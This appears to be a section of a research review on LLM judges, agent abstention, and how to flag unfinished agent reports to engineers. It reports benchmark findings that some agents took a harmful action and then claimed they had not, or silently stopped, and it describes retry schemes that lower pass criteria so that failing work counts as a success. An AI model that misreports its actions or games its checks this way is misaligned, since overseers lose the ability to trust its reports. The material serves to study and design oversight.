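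| Fault in | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Two of the models that served as judges for GSAR did worse on reports, with 38.0% for GPT-5.4 and 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Equal scores counted as misses, and a judge that uses a coarse scale often gives equal scores, so these rates don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Equal scores are still a problem for a planner, because it won't learn about a fault that doesn't change the verdict.

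The judges did better when they assessed one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. This supports GSAR's practice of judging claims separately. However, judges that saw the whole work were better at noticing when it had drifted off topic, so a judge that checks only individual claims could miss a report that never answers the engineer's question. None of the judges tested was as recent as the best models of late 2026, and none could abstain.

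Small models that check their own work seem to add even less. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the judge rejected three results, not counting plans, and one rejection led to a different answer that passed. Simple code checks, which used no model calls, rejected 24 results and led to eight such corrections. In its one success, the judge noticed that the agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, which three more lines of code would have caught. The judge was more useful in informal runs with larger models, because it rejected some fluent answers that passed every code check but that the evidence did not support.

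### How well models abstain

The most detailed evidence on abstaining comes from agents, not judges. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs. In the other, a single change makes it wrong to proceed, for example a file labelled as the 2024 edition when the official register lists 2025. An agent passes the pair only if it does the first task and declines or asks for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always declines passes no pairs.

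The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. Whether an agent could do a task had almost no relation to whether it declined the matching one.

These averages give a rough idea of how informative an abstention is. The models failed 19.4% of the tasks they should have done, and some of those failures were mistakes rather than refusals, so they wrongly declined at most that share. An abstention was therefore at least three times as likely when the agent should have abstained as when it should have done the task. That is useful, but it may not be enough if few tasks call for abstention. If one in ten does, a ratio of three makes an abstention correct only about a quarter of the time.

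Models passed 67% of the pairs in which a necessary tool was missing, but only 28% of those in which the evidence conflicted. If judges have the same weakness, the code for conflicting evidence will be the least reliable of the four. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the agents that wrongly went ahead had already received the warning sign from a tool.

An agent may stop without giving the planner any information it can use to revise the plan. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took no harmful action but never said that they were declining. In another 2.6%, they took the harmful action and then claimed they hadn't. A planner should therefore check the record of tool calls as well as the agent's message.

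*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions that have no answer, found a similar pattern. Models were usually right when they abstained, but they abstained too rarely, and more accurate models were no better at abstaining. These models were answering questions, though, rather than judging reports.

Few studies give judges the option to abstain. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), models rated answers to questions about images and could reply "N/A" if they could not assess one. On one class of samples designed to expose bias, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so almost half the time, whereas LLaVA-Critic seldom did. When the models did give a rating, it was as unreliable as before. The abstention rate thus depends heavily on the model, so a developer who replaces the judge has to measure it again.

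### When the judge abstains too readily

A judge that abstains too often can start the kind of loop that abstention was meant to end. Suppose a developer in the illustrative example tells the judge to abstain whenever it is uncertain. It now abstains on 80% of undecidable reports instead of 60%, but also on 40% of fixable reports and 30% of valid ones. The judge correctly abstains on 40 more undecidable reports per 1,000, but if every abstention leads to a new plan, the agent starts 290 needless investigations instead of 65. Only 36% of abstentions involve an undecidable report.

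Pavlíček and colleagues found that their fact-checker sometimes abstained needlessly. Of the 215 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, it labelled 34 as lacking enough information. In 33 of those cases, the judge had received all the evidence that human annotators considered sufficient. The judge abstained in 15 of them. In the other 18, it reached a verdict, but a program overruled it because the judge's reply broke one of the program's rules.

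One such claim was that Labor Day cannot honour the contributions of workers. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and correctly explained that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". A planner would have responded by looking for more evidence, although the judge only needed to correct its verdict.

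The study also tested a version in which a model read the evidence, decided whether it was sufficient and, if not, searched for whatever it thought was missing. This version used at least about twice as many model calls and was no more accurate. That is unsurprising, since the claims came with small collections of evidence and the first search had almost always found everything. With millions of passages to search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate search methods recovered the loss. All of these runs used the same small model, so a better one might search more successfully.

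The program around the planner can catch some needless abstentions. If the judge abstains for lack of the slow-query log after the agent has supplied it, the program should treat this as a judge failure and not request another plan. This requires recording what evidence each abstention listed as missing and comparing that with the evidence collected since. The program can also call the judge a second time before starting a new investigation, which adds only one call. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent 293 identical requests twice, the judge changed its verdict on 20 of them. A second call won't help if the judge misreads a log the same way each time.

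The judge could also look for the missing evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts judges that read only what they are given with judges that can open files, run programs or search for documents before judging. The survey found that the judges that can gather evidence had an uneven advantage on existing benchmarks, which mostly test whether a judge shares people's preferences rather than whether it finds the right evidence.

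A second paper that uses the name *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge of this kind. The judge breaks a task into checks and returns "success" if all of them pass, "failure" if any fails and "uncertain" otherwise. When it needs more evidence, it lists the checks it cannot settle, and another model inspects the computer and reports back. The number of these inspections is fixed in advance, so the judge cannot search endlessly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) likewise sends uncertain cases to a second round of evaluation. Its judge then decided more cases than if it had abstained at once, and the error rate among its verdicts stayed within the chosen limit in every test.

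Extra checks of this kind would also make the remaining abstentions more informative. If they settled four out of five abstentions on valid and fixable reports in the original example and none on undecidable ones, a report that still drew an abstention would be 90% likely to be undecidable, up from 65%.

Developers can use the paired design of Liu, Zhang and colleagues to measure whether their judge abstains too readily. To do so, they take reports with complete evidence, copy each one, and remove from the copy the record that settles the question. The judge should rule on the complete version and abstain on the copy. The ratio of the two abstention rates determines how strongly the planner should respond to an abstention. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) examines whether models choose "unknown" mainly on difficult medical questions, but difficulty is not quite the right criterion for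 a planner. If a report is hard to judge even though its evidence settles the question, the system needs a better judge rather than another investigation.

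## Should an unfinished result be delivered with a warning?

Suppose the checkout agent has used both of its replans. Its last plan requested the slow-query log, but the agent was denied access, so the judge still abstains. The agent has three sound findings and a diagnosis it could not confirm. The developer has to decide in advance what the program does with them.

| Option | What the engineer receives | What can go wrong |
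|---|---|---|
| Withhold the report | A notice that the investigation failed, or nothing | The engineer repeats work the agent has already done |
| Deliver it unmarked | The full report, as if it had passed | The engineer takes a guess for a finding |
| Deliver it with a banner | The full report under a warning | The engineer overlooks the warning or follows the diagnosis anyway |
| Deliver only the supported parts | Three findings and no cause | The engineer never sees a lead that may be right |
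| Hand the case to a person | Help from a colleague with database access | Nobody with access is available |

Delivering an unfinished result without a warning is the hardest option to defend, because people seldom check an answer that looks normal. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people used either a language model or an ordinary search engine to find out which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. For one car, the model tended to give a cargo figure that was far too small, and nobody who saw the wrong figure looked it up again. The right car was chosen by 47% of the people using the model and 93% of those using the search engine.

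### A warning or a refusal

Kamelhar recommends delivering the report with a banner because "silent suppression is a worse failure mode than a visible warning". The three findings are useful to the engineer even without a cause, and the engineer could take silence to mean that the agent is still working or found nothing wrong. But this argument doesn't rule out openly refusing to deliver the report. A notice that the investigation failed, and why, would also avoid silence, and it wouldn't give the engineer an unsupported diagnosis.

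Afoud and Wu would rather an agent refuse than deliver an unfinished result with a warning. In their design, an agent that runs out of attempts returns an abstention that names the failed check and the evidence inspected, "not a degraded answer". They are concerned about calling programs that cannot tell a plausible answer from a failure. If every answer has passed its checks, the calling program does not have to detect a warning. The full design would also store each part of the work that passed, so that refusing one part would not require discarding the rest, but the pilot did not include this store.

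The two positions suit different readers. An engineer can investigate an unconfirmed diagnosis further, but a program that automatically tries to repair the reported fault might cancel a database query that was saving customers' orders and leave the real fault, a congested network, in place.

The purpose of the result also matters. tianpan.co's *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write*, a practitioner's article, suggests that an agent may show old data on a dashboard if it says how old they are, but should not use them to answer a question about an account balance. The article also describes customer service agents at Cox Automotive that hand the conversation to a person at the dealership when they reach a limit on cost or length.

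### How the flag reaches the reader

The banner displays the degraded flag, which every step between the agent's loop and whoever acts on the report must preserve. In GSAR's algorithm, the loop's code sets the flag when no replans remain. This is safer than asking the model to mention the failure, because a model may omit the warning from otherwise fluent text.

The tianpan.co article recommends a separate "degraded" field. The code around the tools sets this field regardless of what the model wrote, and the user interface displays it as a banner. In the article's example, the field lists the unavailable tool, the time of the last data and what the user should verify. Developers can test the field by making tools fail on purpose and counting how many of the resulting answers have it set. The article suggests a target of 95–99%. It also claims that users trust an agent more when it discloses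 such problems, but gives no data.

GSAR's published algorithm returns the report, its score, the number of replans and the flag. With only these values, an interface could show little more than "this report failed its check". The judge's output contains why the report failed, and Kamelhar advises developers to save that output with the agent's state, where the program can fetch it.

A single flag on the whole report is easy to lose. An engineer may copy one paragraph into a ticket, or another agent may summarise the report. Each claim therefore needs its own status, and a summary of a degraded report should inherit the flag. Any program that acts on reports should check the flag itself and treat a missing one as a failure:

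```
if the degraded flag is present and false,
        and the judge found the claim behind the action grounded:
    allow the automatic action
else:
    notify the engineer
```

The second condition is necessary because a report can pass with an unsupported diagnosis, as the first checkout report did with a score of 0.82.

### A banner for the checkout report

Code can fill in most of the banner from the record of tool calls and the judge's lists of claims:

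> **This report is unfinished because the cause of the slow checkout page is not confirmed.** The agent checked the processor figures, the checkout log and the payment log, and revised its plan twice. It could not get access to the database's slow-query log. The evidence indicates that the checkout servers were half idle and that requests waited for the database, and the payment log showed nothing unusual. A slow query may have caused the wait, but a slow network would have the same effect. The report still lacks the slow-query log for the minutes around the alert and the travel time of messages between the two servers. The next step is for someone with database access to read the log. Automatic repairs are off.

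The diagnosis in the report needs its own label, such as "not confirmed: slow-query log missing", because an engineer may go straight to that sentence. If the judge crashed instead of abstaining, the banner should state that nobody has checked the report. Otherwise the engineer may look for a nonexistent gap in the evidence.

### Lowering the standard

Some systems make the check easier to pass after each failure. Bernstein's *Retry budget (criterion-aware)* documents this option in a program that coordinates AI agents. For example, a developer can allow three retries and list coverage (usually the share of the code that the tests run), tests and style as the criteria to relax. The first retry then lowers the requirement for coverage, the second for tests, and the third for style.

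A warning label records that the result missed the standard, whereas lowering the standard lets the same result count as a success. If GSAR lowered its pass mark from 0.80 to 0.75 after a failure, the report about the overloaded server, which scored 0.757, would pass unchanged, even though a log contradicts one of its claims. An engineer who saw only "passed" would have no reason to look for the error.

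Bernstein records which criterion it lowered on each retry, the current level of every criterion and a reason. According to the documentation, this record is for logs and retry decisions, but a developer could also attach it to the finished work as a label.

Relaxing a criterion is reasonable if the people who use the result have agreed that it is optional. Untidy code can often be fixed later, but Bernstein's example relaxes coverage and tests, which help catch faults, before it relaxes style. In the checkout case, evidence of the cause is not optional, because the purpose of the investigation is to find the cause.

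### How readers respond to general warnings

Kamelhar did not test GSAR's warning banner on readers, so the experiments can't show whether an engineer would notice it or act differently because of it.

The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots, search tools and simulated advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews many of these studies and finds that general warnings about mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail was more promising. None of the 18 studies it lists tested a report from an agent that had carried out its own investigation. No trial of a warning banner on such a report has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist.

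*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when they saw a prominent warning and 15.3% when they didn't.

The trial does not rule out an effect of warnings, because its 95% confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds that a student changed the diagnosis. The students also rarely followed the advice, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. An engineer under pressure to restore a checkout page may rely on a report much more.

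*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that stayed on the screen while 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners stating that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

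These results don't rule out a small benefit, since the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right include reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. An engineer also has less personal stake in a diagnosis than in a quarrel, and may find the diagnosis easier to discount. But the experiment shows that lower trust does not prove that a banner works. An engineer may distrust the report and still spend the first half hour investigating the database it named as the cause.

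### When a warning improves decisions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, obtained a better result with a general disclaimer. They recruited 400 people to answer questions, read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. The researchers had chosen the advice so that about half of it was wrong. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, these were the results when the advice differed from a person's first answer:

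| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify the advice | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |

The disclaimer did not significantly improve this ratio when people estimated how many objects were in a picture. Only one of the 12 comparisons of the ratio across tasks, measures and types of warning was statistically significant (the one in the table), so the benefit could be due to chance.

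The ratio is still the right quantity to measure, because it determines whether delivering an unconfirmed diagnosis is better than withholding it. Suppose the diagnosis is right with probability p, following a right one saves B minutes, and following a wrong one wastes L minutes. If engineers follow a share a of right diagnoses and a share f of wrong ones, delivery saves time on average when:

a / f > (1 − p)L / (pB)

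With p = 0.4 and both B and L at 30 minutes, the ratio must exceed 1.5. At the rates in the table, a diagnosis without a disclaimer would waste about two minutes on average, while one with a disclaimer would save a little over half a minute. A disclaimer that made engineers follow right and wrong diagnoses half as often would only halve the loss. To turn the loss into a gain, the disclaimer has to help engineers tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

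### Marking the doubtful claim

A mark beside a doubtful claim can do this if the reader can check it. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people compare cars using a language model that was likely to get the last comparison wrong at first. For some of them, the program highlighted in red every figure the model had given a probability of 50% or less. In the last comparison, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when high-confidence figures were also highlighted in green.

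The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to check. Among people who asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question in the last task, compared with 2 of 19 without it. In the previous task, where the model's answers were largely reliable, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so.

The experiment's design favoured highlighting, because the doubtful figures really were likely to be wrong and the researchers had arranged for a second query to return correct information. An engineer who sees "slow-query log missing" can benefit in the same way only if someone can open the log. Even with highlighting, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

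Other experiments show that marks can mislead readers or make them too cautious. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to 4,927 US adults. Highlighting the AI's confidence lowered trust whether that confidence was high or low. Links to references raised trust, even when the links were broken or invented. Developers should therefore use code to generate the links in an agent's report from the tool-call log, so that each link leads to a real entry.

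In Bo and colleagues' estimation task, highlighting uncertain words cut the share of people who fully adopted good advice from 47% to 30%. Their program highlighted words the model had given a low probability, which is a different signal from missing evidence. A judge's note that nobody has read the slow-query log might be more useful because it also shows what to check.

Experts need such marks too. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. The trial did not test warnings, but a well-placed mark might have helped these physicians.

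### Repeated warnings

Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people learn to ignore unfounded warnings, a pattern researchers call alarm fatigue. They suggest showing the disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. Their experiment, with four questions per person, was too short to test this.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) interprets a survey of 52 people as a sign that people overlook familiar banners. The survey's 378 ratings showed no significant effect of a disclaimer's position, and the survey did not measure what happens when the same person sees the same warning for weeks. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more.

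False alarms are worth limiting even without data on fatigue. Suppose 10 of 100 reports contain a wrong diagnosis, and the banner appears on 8 of them. If it also appears on 27 of the 90 sound reports, only 23% of flagged reports are wrong, and an engineer could reasonably start to skip the warning. If it appears on 4 sound reports instead, two thirds of flagged reports are wrong. Switching to a new judge model can suddenly change these numbers, because some judges are much stricter than others.

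### A trial with engineers

The missing trial would give on-call engineers simulated faults with known causes and let them open further logs. Each report would contain a diagnosis that the agent could not confirm, and half of these diagnoses would be correct. The engineers would receive one of five versions at random: the unmarked report, the report with a general warning, the report with a specific banner and marks beside the claims, only the supported findings, or a refusal that gives the reason.

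The researchers should record the engineer's first action, whether the engineer looked for the missing evidence, any harmful repairs, and how long the engineer took to find the real cause. Questions about trust could supplement these measures but not replace them.

Suppose a specific banner reduced the share of engineers who follow a wrong diagnosis from 50% to 30%. The trial would need about 93 wrong diagnoses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If every engineer handled ten faults, five of them with a wrong diagnosis, all five versions together would require about 93 engineers. The trial would need somewhat more than that in practice, because decisions by the same engineer tend to be similar.

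A second stage could follow the engineers for several weeks, with one group seeing the banner on a tenth of reports and a second group seeing it on half. If the second group stopped opening the missing logs, a developer would have to make the judge more selective before relying on the banner.
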